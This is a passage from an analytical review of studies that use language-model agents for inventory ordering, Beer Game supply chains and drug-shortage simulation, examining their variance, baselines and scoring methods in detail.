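A common way to make a language model less erratic is to ask the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this for every order, first with ten samples and then with a hundred, the latter requiring 10,000 model answers per game. The runs still differed widely, and extreme orders still occurred.

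They attribute this to the model's lack of a stable policy for controlling inventory. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods in transit, and further samples contain the same poor reasoning. They add that voting rarely removes all the randomness, and that the supply chain amplifies what remains.

Amplification can't be the full explanation, though. In the paper's simplified system, cutting the variance of every firm's errors to a tenth would cut the decision part to a tenth at every firm, including the factory. If ten votes made little difference, either most of the local randomness remained after voting or the agents react more strongly to small differences than the textbook rule does.

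Both are plausible. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of ordering 8 cases and a 45% chance of ordering 12. A vote over ten samples, with ties broken at random, would still pick 12 about 38% of the time, and a vote over a hundred would do so about 16% of the time. Agents in two runs that begin identically would therefore soon place different orders, and from then on their stocks and backlogs would no longer match. A model that responds to a slightly larger backlog with a much larger order will then drive the runs further apart, even if it always responds to the same situation in the same way.

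The experiment also tested only majority voting, which suits questions with one right answer. Orders are numbers, and a vote counts 11, 12 and 13 as three separate answers even though they nearly agree, while a median would give 12. Other researchers have averaged ten answers from an agent in a simulated epidemic, and the failure of voting in the Beer Game is little evidence of whether averaging works.

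Independent evidence suggests that these models give too little weight to goods in transit. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, had GPT and DeepSeek models play a 20-week Beer Game and used a regression to estimate how each agent's orders responded to its stock and to the goods it had on order. A sensible player would cut its next order by the same amount for a case on its way as for a case in the warehouse. In every configuration tested, the models cut it by less for the case on its way, a mistake human players also make.

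The prompt may be part of the problem. The version that Long and colleagues print shows an agent its last order but includes goods in transit only as an optional field. Delivery takes three weeks, so two older orders may also be outstanding. However, they report that telling agents about the pipeline had limited benefits and often made the bullwhip worse.

### Training on the cost of the whole chain

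Long and colleagues then changed the model itself by training Qwen-3 4B with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method. The model plays a group of complete games, and the training program compares each game's cost with the group's average. The program then makes the decisions from cheaper games more likely and those from more expensive games less likely. One shared model plays all four roles, and the score is the cost of the entire chain. After training, each copy again sees only its own firm's stock and orders.

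The trained model's mean cost was 952, down 40% from the untrained model's 1,585. Its coefficient of variation fell from 26% to 13%, and even its worst game, at 1,353, cost less than the untrained model's average. Long and colleagues trained the model on random demand drawn from Poisson and truncated normal distributions, and tested it on the step in demand from four to eight. Because the test pattern differed from the training demand, the result is modest evidence that the training carries over to other demand patterns.

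Training each firm separately, on its own costs, produced a team that did worse than the untrained model and still placed extreme orders late in the game. The likely reason is that a wholesaler can protect itself with large, erratic orders, while much of the resulting cost falls on the distributor and doesn't count against the wholesaler's score.

Jiang and colleagues found something similar without any training. When they replaced the weaker model at one firm upstream of the retailer with a stronger one, that firm's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose, because the firm was still responding to distorted orders and acting in its own interest. The problem disappeared when all the firms could see each other's stock and backlog.

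Sharing information between only two firms may be enough to steady a team's orders. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) replaced two models in a team of small Llama models with stronger ones that shared information with each other. The team's order variance fell to a level similar to that of an all-Qwen team, which had been steadier than the original Llama team.

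### A limit on spending

A budget limit requires no training, so a firm can use it with models it only rents. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. This cap stops an agent that overreacts to a shortage from placing an enormous order.

For the untrained Qwen-3 4B, the budget cut the mean cost by 22%, to about 1,240, and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%. The highest cost fell by 45%, to roughly 1,570, slightly below the untrained model's average without a budget. Training seems to reduce relative variation about as well, with a coefficient of 13%, and the trained model's costs were lower overall. Adding the budget to the trained model helped only a little.

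The benefit of a budget varied by model. In the 20-week games, it reduced mean cost by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 25% for GPT-5 mini and just 3% for a Qwen model. GPT-5 mini's coefficient of variation fell only from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance with thirty runs.

The limit also needs a forecast of total demand, which is usually unknown in a crisis. Suppose a firm expects to sell four cases a week for 25 weeks, or 100 cases in total. If each case costs one unit of money, its budget is 200, twice the expected cost. Now suppose demand jumps to twelve cases a week after week four. Even an agent that orders exactly what customers buy runs out of money after about week 19 and can order nothing for the rest of the game. The limit would therefore cause a shortage in a severe shock, even if it prevents panic buying in a mild one. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a limit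 set too tight stops an agent from responding to a real shock, but they didn't test a demand surge larger than the one used to set the budget.

### Steadier than people

Jiang and colleagues found that language-model teams are much steadier than human ones, which may seem to conflict with this instability. They compared the variance of orders in their 32 runs per configuration with published results from two groups of human players. Customer demand was a random whole number from 0 to 8 each week.

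| Players, without information sharing | Mean order variance | Median order variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 |
| People, UTD study | 8,434 | 20 |
| People, UW–Madison study | 1,148 | 31 |

The human averages are dozens or hundreds of times higher than the models' because a small number of people placed absurdly large orders. The medians are close, with 19 for DeepSeek-V3 and 20 in the UTD study. Typical human play was only a little more variable than typical play by the models, and in one comparison it was less variable. The models' main advantage was that their worst play was far less extreme.

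The student results collected by Long and colleagues also show that the language models were more consistent than people. Eleven teams playing for 20 weeks had costs between 696 and 8,785, after the removal of one team whose cost was 208,920. Their coefficient of variation was about 93%, twice that of the least stable model.

The two studies also measure different kinds of variation. Jiang and colleagues mostly measure how much orders vary during a game and compare the result with human teams. Long and colleagues measure how much the same week's order differs between identical games. An agent can vary its orders less than people do during a game and still be too erratic for a planner who expects the same recommendation from the same data. Results also differ between human teams partly because their members differ in skill. Thirty runs of one model have no such differences, yet their costs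 still varied by a quarter to a half.

The human averages deserve the same caution when they serve as a target to beat. Long and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini with no special help cost 33% less than the student teams, at 2,142 against 3,207. But the median student team cost 1,735, and seven of the eleven were cheaper than GPT-5 mini's average. A few disastrous teams account for the model's apparent advantage. The headline saving of 80% is more secure, since it compares a cost of 652 with the same 3,207, and no student team came in below 652. (It is less clear which model earned it. The text credits Qwen-3 4B, while the appendix lists the result under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.)

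A simple ordering rule would be a more demanding comparison than students. Jiang and colleagues tried one that sets its stock target from a moving average of recent demand and allows for goods on the way. It showed no statistically significant bullwhip and no neglect of goods in transit. They count this against the rule because they wanted to simulate human behaviour and the rule did not make human mistakes. A firm choosing something to run its warehouse would count it in the rule's favour. Jiang and colleagues don't report the rule's costs, and the cost tables of Long and colleagues include no such rule, so neither study shows whether even the trained model's cost of 952 is good.

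### One step in demand and one set of delays

The introduction to the 2026 paper lists lead time among the things the testbed can analyse, but the experiments never change it. The appendices add tables for the 20-week game, but these use the same classical two-week delays and don't vary the severity of the shock. Apart from the run at constant demand, the reported tests use the step from four cases to eight. None includes a surge to twelve or sixteen, a gradual rise, a temporary spike or a supplier failure.

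The stress never increased across the thirty repeats, so they don't show how much any of these agents could take before failing. The trained model's variation might stay near 13% if demand tripled or deliveries took five weeks, or it might rise sharply. Lead time would be a good setting to change next, since the growth factor in the simplified system rises as lead time does.

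## Inventory agents under volatile demand and longer delivery times

A longer lead time makes ordering harder even for a single firm with no other agents in its supply chain, because the firm has to forecast demand further ahead. Inventory theory has a simple formula for the extra stock this requires, which also shows how an agent can follow the same policy and pass a test at one lead time but fail at another.

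### Safety stock and lead time

Suppose a shop orders every day and the goods arrive L days later. If today's order is too small, the shop can correct it with tomorrow's order at the earliest, and those goods arrive in L + 1 days. Stock on hand and in transit therefore has to cover L + 1 days of demand. If daily demand is independent with standard deviation σ, the variance over that stretch is (L + 1)σ², and the reserve above average demand should be

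safety stock = zσ√(L + 1)

where z sets the risk the shop accepts. For normally distributed demand, z = 1.65 leaves about a 5% chance of running out. With σ = 20 and L = 1, the shop needs 1.65 × 20 × √2, or about 47 units. With L = 8 it needs 99.

| Lead time (days) | Daily standard deviation | Safety stock needed | Chance of running out with a fixed buffer of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 47 | 5% |
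| 8 | 20 | 99 | 22% |
| 1 | 40 | 93 | 20% |
| 8 | 40 | 198 | 35% |

An agent that always holds 47 spare units looks well calibrated in the first row but falls short of the 95% standard in the other three, even if it forecasts average demand perfectly. An agent that always holds 198 meets the standard in every row, but in the first it carries about four times the reserve it needs, so a test has to score cost as well as service.

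The formula assumes that average demand is constant. If it jumps from 100 to 200 units per period, with σ = 25 and a four-period lead time, customers want 1,000 units over five periods instead of 500, but the safety stock is only 92. No reasonable safety stock would cover that extra demand, so the agent has to detect the jump and change its forecast.

### AIM-Bench

An early language-model example, *InvAgent* (Quan and Liu, 2024), included a demand shift of this kind. Customers bought 0 to 4 units per period for four periods and 5 to 8 for the next eight. But the agents knew the demand distribution in every period, so they didn't have to detect the change. The published charts show a single run.

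A year later, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models in five environments:

- The newsvendor problem is a single order for a single selling period, with uncertain demand and worthless leftovers.
- Multi-period replenishment has one firm that carries stock forward, with both demand and lead times random.
- The Beer Game has a fixed lead time and unpredictable partners.
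- The two-level warehouse network lets small warehouses order from a central one or directly from the manufacturer.
- The supply chain network has a normal supplier and a faster, more expensive one.

The newsvendor task measures how far a model's order q falls short of the best order q*. People in this task tend to start from average demand μ and adjust too little:

q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ)

An anchor factor α of 0 means the agent orders the optimal amount, and 1 means it orders the average, with no safety stock. GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, so its order fell on the opposite side of the average from the optimum, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. The same agent's factor can vary between settings. The agent with the constant buffer of 47 units would score 0 in the first row of the table above, about 0.5 in the next two and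 0.76 in the last.

Zhao and colleagues also measured demand chasing, the correlation between an order and the previous period's demand, and found less of it in the models than in people. A model whose average bias resembles that of people may still differ from them in its extreme orders. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports tests of language models on the tasks from nine published operations experiments. The models often reproduced the human effect but not the spread of human answers.

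In the other four environments the main score is average cost per period:

| Model | Beer Game | Multi-period replenishment | Two-level warehouses | Supply chain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.71 | 332 | 879 | 657 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.38 | 542 | 1,549 | 773 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 21.28 | 649 | 1,779 | 1,039 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.72 | 794 | 1,048 | 1,007 |
| GPT-4o | 15.14 | 1,090 | 1,498 | 1,376 |

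The models' ranking nearly reverses between the table's first two columns. GPT-4o falls from second in the Beer Game to last in multi-period replenishment, while Gemini rises from last to second. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models have more trouble with uncertain timing than with uncertain quantities. They may be right, but the two environments also differ in the number of firms and in how customers behave. A tester could isolate timing by running the replenishment task twice on the same demand, once with fixed lead times and once with random ones. The table also gives only averages, with no spread, so small gaps, such as the one between GPT-4o and DeepSeek in the Beer Game, may be due to chance.

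Holding more stock did not guarantee fewer shortages. In the replenishment task, Qwen held enough stock for nearly seven periods of demand on average and ran out in 26% of periods. GPT-4.1 held enough for 2.4 periods and ran out in 25%, so it must have timed its orders better.

Zhao and colleagues prefer to measure the distance between the agent's orders and the best orders given the demand and deliveries that actually occurred. This separates the models more clearly than shortage rates do. But the best orders in hindsight include no safety stock, because they are calculated from known demand, so a prudent reserve counts as an error. An agent that simply ordered expected demand, a habit the newsvendor task penalizes, could therefore score better than one that held extra stock to guard against shortages.

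### InventoryBench

InventoryBench, a newer benchmark from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), varies lead time while holding demand fixed. Each of its 1,320 cases follows one product for about fifty periods. Baek, Fu and colleagues generated 720 cases from ten demand patterns, including steady demand, sudden jumps and drops, trends, seasonality and temporary spikes. The other 600 use the 2019 sales of 200 H&M products, and in these the agent also sees the date and a product description.

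Each demand series appears under three lead-time settings. Goods arrive immediately in the first and after four periods in the second. In the third, they arrive after one, two or three periods or never, with equal probability. Profit per sale is 1, 4 or 19 times the cost of holding a unit for one period. The score is profit divided by what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with no leftover stock, and it cannot fall below zero.

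Baek and colleagues compared a simple ordering rule, a language model ordering alone, a model that revises the rule's order and a model that supplies the rule with forecasts. The rule sets its stock target at (L + 1) times average demand plus the safety stock formula above, and it caps each order. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SabreAgent*, later recalculated the published scores by lead time and added two yardsticks that use knowledge of the future. These are the results for the synthetic demand patterns:

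| Method | Immediate delivery | Four periods | Random, with lost orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.818 | 0.536 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 0.837 | 0.490 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 0.825 | 0.434 | 0.387 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast alone | 0.839 | 0.317 | 0.396 |
| Gemini revises the rule's order | 0.839 | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| Gemini supplies forecasts to the rule | 0.860 | 0.558 | 0.243 |
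| Best constant target, chosen in hindsight | 0.837 | 0.622 | 0.465 |
| Perfect foresight | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.680 |

With immediate delivery, the three models working alone score within 0.014 of each other, so testing only that condition would miss the differences that appear under harder ones. GPT-5 Mini beats Grok by 0.17 with a four-period delay but loses to it by 0.21 when orders can be lost. The H&M cases show the same reversal. Gemini works best supplying forecasts to the rule when lead times are fixed, and making the final decision itself when orders can be lost.

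The rule fails in the last column because it keeps counting lost orders as goods on the way. Suppose it has estimated average demand at 100 and σ at 25, with a promised lead time of two periods and z = 1.65. Its target is 371 units, and the cap limits its first order to 141. If that order never arrives, the rule behaves from then on as if its target were 230, although customers will want about 300 units over three periods. Each further loss lowers the effective target again, until the rule stops ordering.

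A language model can notice when shipments have been lost. In one H&M case, the rule counted 936 units in the pipeline and recommended ordering nothing. Gemini inferred that several overdue shipments had been lost, cut the figure to 390 and ordered 210. But the model did not always catch the problem. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, one case involved losing a quarter of orders, and the model sometimes followed the rule's low recommendation where students ordered more.

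### Agents that barely respond to costs

If holding a unit costs as much as losing a sale, the formula's z is 0 and the firm should hold no safety stock. If losing a sale costs 19 times as much, z is 1.65. To check whether the agents adjusted, Baek and colleagues measured the share of periods that ended with stock left over. As shortages became more costly, that share rose from 47% to 60% for the rule and from 74% to 76% for Gemini working alone.

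This is close to the fixed buffer in the worked example, and how much it lowers the score depends on the setting in the same way. With steady demand, a four-period delay and cheap storage, Gemini alone scored 0.842 against the rule's 0.876. With expensive storage, it scored 0.015 against 0.519. GPT-5 Mini had leftover stock in 54% to 58% of periods, a share that was also nearly flat but much lower than Gemini's. It scored far better than Gemini when storage was expensive (0.187) and slightly worse when storage was cheap (0.809).

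Scores can't fall below zero, so some of these failures may be larger than they look. With a four-period delay and expensive storage, Gemini alone averaged 0.000 on six of the ten demand patterns. An agent that narrowly lost money and one that lost many times its revenue would both get that score, so the benchmark can't measure tail outcomes in the settings where we would expect them.

Better information alone may not improve a language model's ordering decisions. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) compared GPT-4o as the decision maker with a system that uses language models to interview a manager and leaves the ordering policy to optimization software. That system's costs were 32.1% lower than GPT-4o's, and its advantage grew with longer lead times. Giving GPT-4o the true parameters brought no statistically significant improvement, which suggests that it had trouble calculating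 the right order quantity even from correct inputs.

### Real shifts and false alarms

The simple rule gives all past demand equal weight, so it adapts slowly when demand changes permanently. Across the two fixed lead times, the rule scored 0.626 on rising trends, and adding Gemini's forecasts raised that to 0.791. On steady demand, the forecasts lowered the score from 0.802 to 0.780, and Gemini alone scored 0.653. The rule alone was best on five of the ten demand patterns, including seasonal demand and changes in variance.

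In one case with steady demand, Gemini mistook a random high for a lasting increase. Demand averaged about 100 with a standard deviation of about 25. When it reached 145 in period 9, Gemini decided that demand had moved to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. The next five values were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Normally distributed demand with this mean and spread reaches 145 about once every 28 periods, so an agent that reacts this way would raise a false alarm once or twice per run.

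Waiting for confirmation also hurts the shop. In a case where demand actually doubled in period 16, Gemini confirmed the change in period 18. With a four-period lead time, an order placed then arrives in period 22, after six periods of doubled demand with deliveries sized for the old level. A longer lead time therefore makes caution more harmful. It also makes a false alarm more harmful, since unneeded goods keep arriving after the agent detects its mistake.

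InventoryBench includes demand shocks of different sizes, with upward jumps of 50%, 100% and 200% and drops of 30% to 70%. The published tables average over these levels, so they don't show whether an agent that handles a 50% jump fails at 200%. Baek and colleagues released the result of every case, so readers could calculate performance at each level, but the estimates would be rough because each level has only two demand sequences.

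The lost-order results also rest on less evidence than the number of cases suggests. As Liu and colleagues point out, all the synthetic cases with random lead times share one sequence of delays and losses, and all the H&M cases share another. An agent that coped well with those two sequences would look robust across 440 cases. In these sequences, 32% and 30% of orders were lost, above the nominal rate of 25%. Baek and colleagues ran one method 100 times on each of the three classroom cases but report no repeated agent runs for the benchmark itself. Long and colleagues found large differences between runs of the Beer Game with identical settings, so any single score here may differ from that agent's average, though averaging over hundreds of cases removes much of that noise.

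### A stronger rule

Baek and colleagues found that combining the rule with a language model beat using either alone, and Gemini revising the rule's orders had the best overall score, 0.538. The size of that success depends on how good the rule is. Liu and colleagues at the online retailer JD.com tried the best constant stock target for each case, which scored 0.589, above every published method. Choosing that target requires knowing future demand, so nobody could use it in practice, but it stays the same for the whole run, however demand changes. With a four-period delay, getting the overall level right seems to have mattered more than all the agents' adjustments.

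They then built a usable controller, SabreAgent, which makes no language-model calls while it runs. When delays are fixed, it simulates stock week by week and orders only for demand that the new goods can still serve. The textbook target instead covers all demand until the goods arrive, including customers who will find the shelf empty and leave. Without any contribution from a language model, SabreAgent scored 0.618. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the runs to draw seasonal curves for the H&M products and propose changes to the ordering rule added 0.014. The final score on the official evaluator was 0.631.

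The comparison slightly favors SabreAgent because its designers exploited the benchmark's free orders and chose the form of one correction after seeing a mismatch in the test results. SabreAgent may also have had better information in the lost-order setting. Liu and colleagues write that the evaluator's in-transit total shows one period later whether an order survived, while in the H&M example above the total still included lost shipments. This possible difference in information doesn't affect the four-period setting, where SabreAgent scored 0.669 on synthetic demand and the best published method scored 0.558.

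Liu and colleagues also brought the language model back into the ordering decision, letting DeepSeek-V4-Flash adjust each order within limits on 124 of the cases. For H&M products, the score fell by 0.030 (standard error 0.011) with a four-period delay and rose by 0.010 (standard error 0.005) with lost orders. The other four changes were within two standard errors of zero. These results fit the earlier pattern, in which the models' judgement helped when orders were lost and their arithmetic hurt when delays were long and predictable, but the sample is small and covers only one model.

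### Models that write the ordering rule

If the language model writes a rule in advance and ordinary code applies it, the model's randomness affects only the writing of the rule, not each period's decision. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) measured this variation by sending GPT-5.6 Sol the same request repeatedly. For a firm with two suppliers, seven of ten resulting algorithms came within 0.05% of the optimal cost and the other three within 0.3%. For supply chains with several levels, the working algorithms differed by 6.8 percentage points. A firm can test all the drafts and choose the best before using it to order real goods, which it can't do with an agent that makes a new decision each week.

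*Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026) tests lead times of 2, 4 and 6 periods with two cost settings and five kinds of demand, all with a mean of 100, and compares each model-written policy with an optimized stock target. Three of the demand settings are normal distributions with standard deviations of 10, 30 and 50. At z = 1.65, the safety stock formula gives 29 units for a standard deviation of 10 and a lead time of 2 periods, but 218 units for a standard deviation of 50 and a lead time of 6. A policy with a fixed buffer therefore could not do well across all the conditions.

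## Simulated drug shortages compared with historical ones

The inventory and Beer Game studies score agents against rules, rival models or students in the same game, so they cannot show whether a simulated crisis unfolds like a real one. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by simulating past drug shortages and comparing the length of each one with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records.

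Language models play the manufacturers, a group of hospitals that buys medicine together, and the FDA. They are meant to act like the real organisations, so a buyer that hoards as real hospitals do counts as a success.

### One simulated quarter

Each period is a quarter of a year. Patients need a constant amount of the drug, set to 1, and each of the n manufacturers starts with a capacity of 1/n. Events in a quarter follow a fixed order:

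1. Disrupted manufacturers learn how much capacity they have lost and for how long. They must report this to the FDA, but their competitors don't see it.
2. The FDA agent reads the reports and last quarter's total supply and demand, and decides whether to issue a public alert.
3. The manufacturers decide whether to expand while the buyer decides how much to order.
4. The simulator divides the order among the manufacturers and records any shortage. New capacity becomes available a quarter later.

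Every agent decides in two stages. The model first turns the raw figures and the text of any alert into a structured summary, with ratings such as low, moderate or high shortage risk. It then chooses an action based on that summary. The ratings are coarse, so a 10% shortage and a 50% shortage might both be rated "high" and lead to similar decisions.

The way the simulator divides orders can also prolong a shortage when one manufacturer doesn't expand. Suppose one of four manufacturers loses 56% of its capacity, which is 14% of the market. The simulator splits the missing 14% equally among the other three, so each needs about 19% more capacity. If two of them expand by 30% and the third does nothing, the two have enough spare capacity to end the shortage. But the rule, as Cui and colleagues write it, gives each of them only its equal share, so the market stays nearly 5% short.

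### Forced and random disruptions

Cui and colleagues collected 2,925 shortage reports from 2023 and 2024, mostly by recovering old copies of the FDA's list from the Internet Archive. Each report concerns one manufacturer's product. They grouped the reports by drug and filtered them, which left 51 resolved shortages to compare with the simulator. These shortages lasted six quarters on average.

In 11 of these, the manufacturer had told the FDA that it was discontinuing the product. Because a disruption is on record, the simulator forces one on a single manufacturer before the first quarter. The size of the disruption is the share of packages discontinued, which averages 56%, and it appears to last for the whole run. In that case, the shortage can end early only if the other manufacturers expand or the buyer orders less.

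The FDA's list gives no cause for the other 40, so the simulator draws disruptions at random. Each manufacturer has a 5% chance per quarter of a disruption that cuts its capacity by 20%. All durations from one quarter to the full length of the run are equally likely. Cui and colleagues took both percentages from *Evaluating quality reward and other interventions to mitigate US drug shortages*, which models the US market for generic drugs.

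The forced cases are a much fairer comparison, because a random run may contain no disruption. The chance of that is 0.95²⁴, or 29%, with four manufacturers and six quarters, and 66% with two manufacturers and four quarters. A run without a disruption can produce a shortage only if the buyer starts hoarding, yet the test compares it with a real shortage that lasted a year or more. Cui and colleagues attribute the poor results on these 40 histories to a mismatch between the histories and the setup.

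### What the 84% measures

The version that Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference reports that ShortageSim reduces the "resolution lag" by up to 84%. For a historical shortage of T quarters, the lag is

lag = 100% × (t − T)/T

where t is the first quarter from which the simulated shortage stays below 0.1% of normal demand. A positive lag means that the simulated shortage lasted too long. If a real shortage lasted eight quarters and the simulated one cleared in the sixth, the lag is −25%.

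For comparison, the same model received a single prompt with a description of the market and an instruction to write out the whole course of the shortage at once. The table gives the average lag for the 11 forced cases, with the standard deviation across three repeats. The last column gives the reduction in the absolute value of the average lag.

| Model | Single prompt | ShortageSim | Reduction |
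|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −28.3% ± 0.2 | 4.5% ± 3.4 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −32.7% ± 0.5 | −9.4% ± 1.4 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −51.9% ± 2.1 | −35.8% ± 3.0 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | −26.6% ± 1.3 | 19.1% ± 0.1 | 28% |

The 84% figure is the best of four results and applies only to the forced cases. It does not mean that the simulated shortages were 84% shorter or that the simulator was right 84% of the time. On the 40 random cases, which the published version reports only for GPT-4o, the average lag was larger with ShortageSim (−34.8%) than with the single prompt (−23.1%).

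An average of signed lags can also be close to zero when every prediction is wrong, and the scoring makes this easier. Each simulation stops after T quarters, the length of the real shortage. If the simulated shortage hasn't ended by then, the scorer sets t to T + 1, as though it had lasted one quarter too long. Suppose five real shortages each lasted six quarters. If four of the simulated shortages never end and the fifth ends in quarter 2, the four lags of +16.7% and one of −66.7% average to zero.

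Any positive lag therefore means that the shortage outlasted the run. Because the shortest history is four quarters, no single lag can exceed 25%. DeepSeek's average lag is 19.1%, so at least 75% of its runs, and possibly all of them, ended with the shortage unresolved. A program that never ended any shortage would score between about 17% and 21% on a set with this average length, which is closer to zero than all four single-prompt results.

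Cui and colleagues compared the absolute lags case by case, so that early and late errors could not cancel out, and ShortageSim was significantly closer to history with all four models. But late errors are capped in this comparison too, which favours whichever method lets shortages last longer. The single prompt is also a weak baseline, because the model has to guess the supply figures that ShortageSim's code calculates. A better baseline would keep the simulator and replace the agents with simple rules, such as a buyer that always orders 1 and manufacturers that expand by a fixed amount after an alert.

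The run length is also a problem because the printed prompts give the buyer and the FDA agent the current quarter and the total number of quarters, which is the historical duration the simulator is supposed to reproduce. The prompts don't identify the total as the historical duration, but a buyer in quarter 7 of 8 could reasonably stop building up stock, which would help the shortage clear on time.

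### What three repeats can detect

The environment has no randomness in the forced cases, so the spread across repeats comes only from the models. For GPT-4o the spread was 3.4 percentage points, which makes the standard error of the average 3.4/√3, or about 2. With only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from about −4% to 13%. The reduction from the single prompt's 28.3% could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 100%. Three repeats are enough to show an improvement, but the estimated 84% reduction is imprecise.

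The results for the random cases are much less certain because the disruptions vary as well. Their standard deviation of 8.7 points gives an interval from −56% to −13%, which includes the single prompt's −23.1%, so three repeats are too few to tell whether ShortageSim was worse there. If two methods each have three repeats with standard deviation s, their averages must differ by about 2.3s to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. That is about 8 points when s is 3.4 and 20 points when s is 8.7.

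Three values also give a poor estimate of the spread. An observed standard deviation of 3.4 is compatible with a true one from 1.8 to 21. Each of the three values also seems to be an average over all the histories in the set, which hides how much individual runs differ. An extreme outcome that occurs in one run out of thirty, like the costliest of the Beer Games that Long and colleagues ran with each model, would appear in only about 10% of sets of three runs.

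Rerunning the same code also doesn't show how results change when researchers revise the code or its prompts. In the September 2025 version, GPT-4o's lag on the forced cases was +8.42% with a single prompt and +1.40% with ShortageSim, a reduction of 83%. By publication, the single-prompt result had shifted 37 percentage points to −28.3%, although the model, the 11 histories and the stated settings were the same. The headline reduction hardly changed. On the random cases, ShortageSim went from slightly better than the single prompt to apparently worse.

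The results vary more between models than between repeated runs. For a six-quarter shortage caused by a discontinued product, Gemini's average lag would end the shortage after about four quarters, while DeepSeek's shortage would probably still be going when the run stopped. Cui and colleagues call the improvement robust across the four providers, which is fair for the comparison with the single prompt, but the models' predictions differ widely from one another.

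### Whether alerts helped

Cui and colleagues turned off the FDA's announcements in only one setting, the forced cases with GPT-4o. The average lag rose from 4.5% to 19.1%, a difference of nearly one quarter for a six-quarter shortage. The true effect may be larger, because 19.1% again means that most or all of the shortages outlasted their runs. They report no spread for the runs without alerts, but if it was similar to the spread with alerts, the gap is too big to be chance.

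In simulations with random disruptions, the FDA agent followed one of two alert policies, either waiting for a confirmed shortage or warning of a possible one. Early warnings raised the buyer's average stockpiling from 7.7% to 16.9% but left total supply almost unchanged. The manufacturers held back because they were unsure about future demand, whereas the buyer risked little by overstocking, since a missing unit cost it 1.1 and a leftover unit only 0.1.

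The evidence that alerts shorten shortages covers only one kind of disruption. For the other kind, the only evidence is that early alerts encourage hoarding. No one tested a disruption probability above 5% or a random magnitude above 0.2. The forced magnitudes differ between drugs, but Cui and colleagues don't break the results down by magnitude, so it's unclear whether alerts stop working when the loss is large.

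The prompts also build in part of the response. They ask each manufacturer to consider whether FDA announcements imply a shortage, and they instruct the buyer to stockpile only after credible signals "such as FDA alerts". Agents that follow such instructions will react to alerts, whatever real firms would do. (The buyer's printed prompt also includes the number of disrupted manufacturers, which the paper's own table of who knows what says it cannot see.)

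### What a match with history can add

A good match would still be useful. The forced cases could expose a simulator that is useless for testing policies because it produces ten-year shortages from minor disruptions, or none from major ones. Comparing a simulator with history is also a more independent check than testing a policy in a second simulator, which may share the first one's assumptions.

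But this comparison checks only duration. The records contain no quarterly figures for supply, stockpiling or investment, so a simulated shortage could last as long as the real one but end for different reasons. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review of simulations with language-model agents, found fundamental problems even in the few studies that quantitatively compared simulations with real data. In simulations of social media, for example, researchers assumed that the models behave like individual people.

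As one check on behaviour, Cui and colleagues report that average supply in the simulator fell as the number of manufacturers rose. They see this as agreement with real markets and cite *Alleviating Drug Shortages* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021). That study found that competition does not necessarily relieve shortages when manufacturers can keep disruptions secret, but can relieve them once the law requires reporting. The simulated manufacturers do have to report, so the study's finding seems to conflict with the simulated result. However, supply and shortages are different measures, and the simulator's group with the most manufacturers has only five histories, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

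Cui and colleagues also left out many of the worst historical shortages. They kept only resolved shortages, excluded drugs with a single manufacturer, and then dropped 22 of the remaining 73 shortages because they had lasted more than three years. They had practical reasons for each step. For example, an unresolved shortage has no known duration. But a simulator that matches the remaining shortages has not been tested even on the hardest cases in the record.

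Simulated results for shocks worse than any on record are even harder to validate, because the agents might respond quite differently to them and there is no real outcome for comparison. Patient demand never changes in ShortageSim, whereas Brookings' *Drug shortages* describes how COVID-19 rapidly increased demand for the drugs used with ventilators. ShortageSim also disrupts each manufacturer independently. With four manufacturers, the probability of two or more new disruptions in the same quarter is only 1.4%, but the failure of a shared raw-material supplier could stop all four at once.

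*Modeling Bounded Rationality in Drug Shortage Pharmacists Using Attention-Guided Dynamic Decomposition* (2026) describes a simulation that gets harder in stages. Its agents manage 19 drugs for 3 weeks under controlled disturbances, then for 10 weeks with delayed and compounding effects, and finally for 52 weeks with the stressors combined. Because the runs get longer as stressors are added, it would be unclear whether a failure in the last stage came from the longer run or the added stressors.

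ShortageSim's settings cannot reproduce even the crisis that Cui and colleagues use to introduce the problem. In 2009 two of the three main manufacturers of propofol, an anaesthetic, halted production, and the third could not expand enough to supply the country. If the three had equal shares, the market lost two thirds of its capacity. A random disruption in ShortageSim removes 20% of the capacity of each manufacturer it hits, so the market would keep 80% even if all three were hit at once. A forced disruption hits only one manufacturer, so it can remove at most a third of the capacity in a market of three.

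## Factories and supplier networks under combined disruptions

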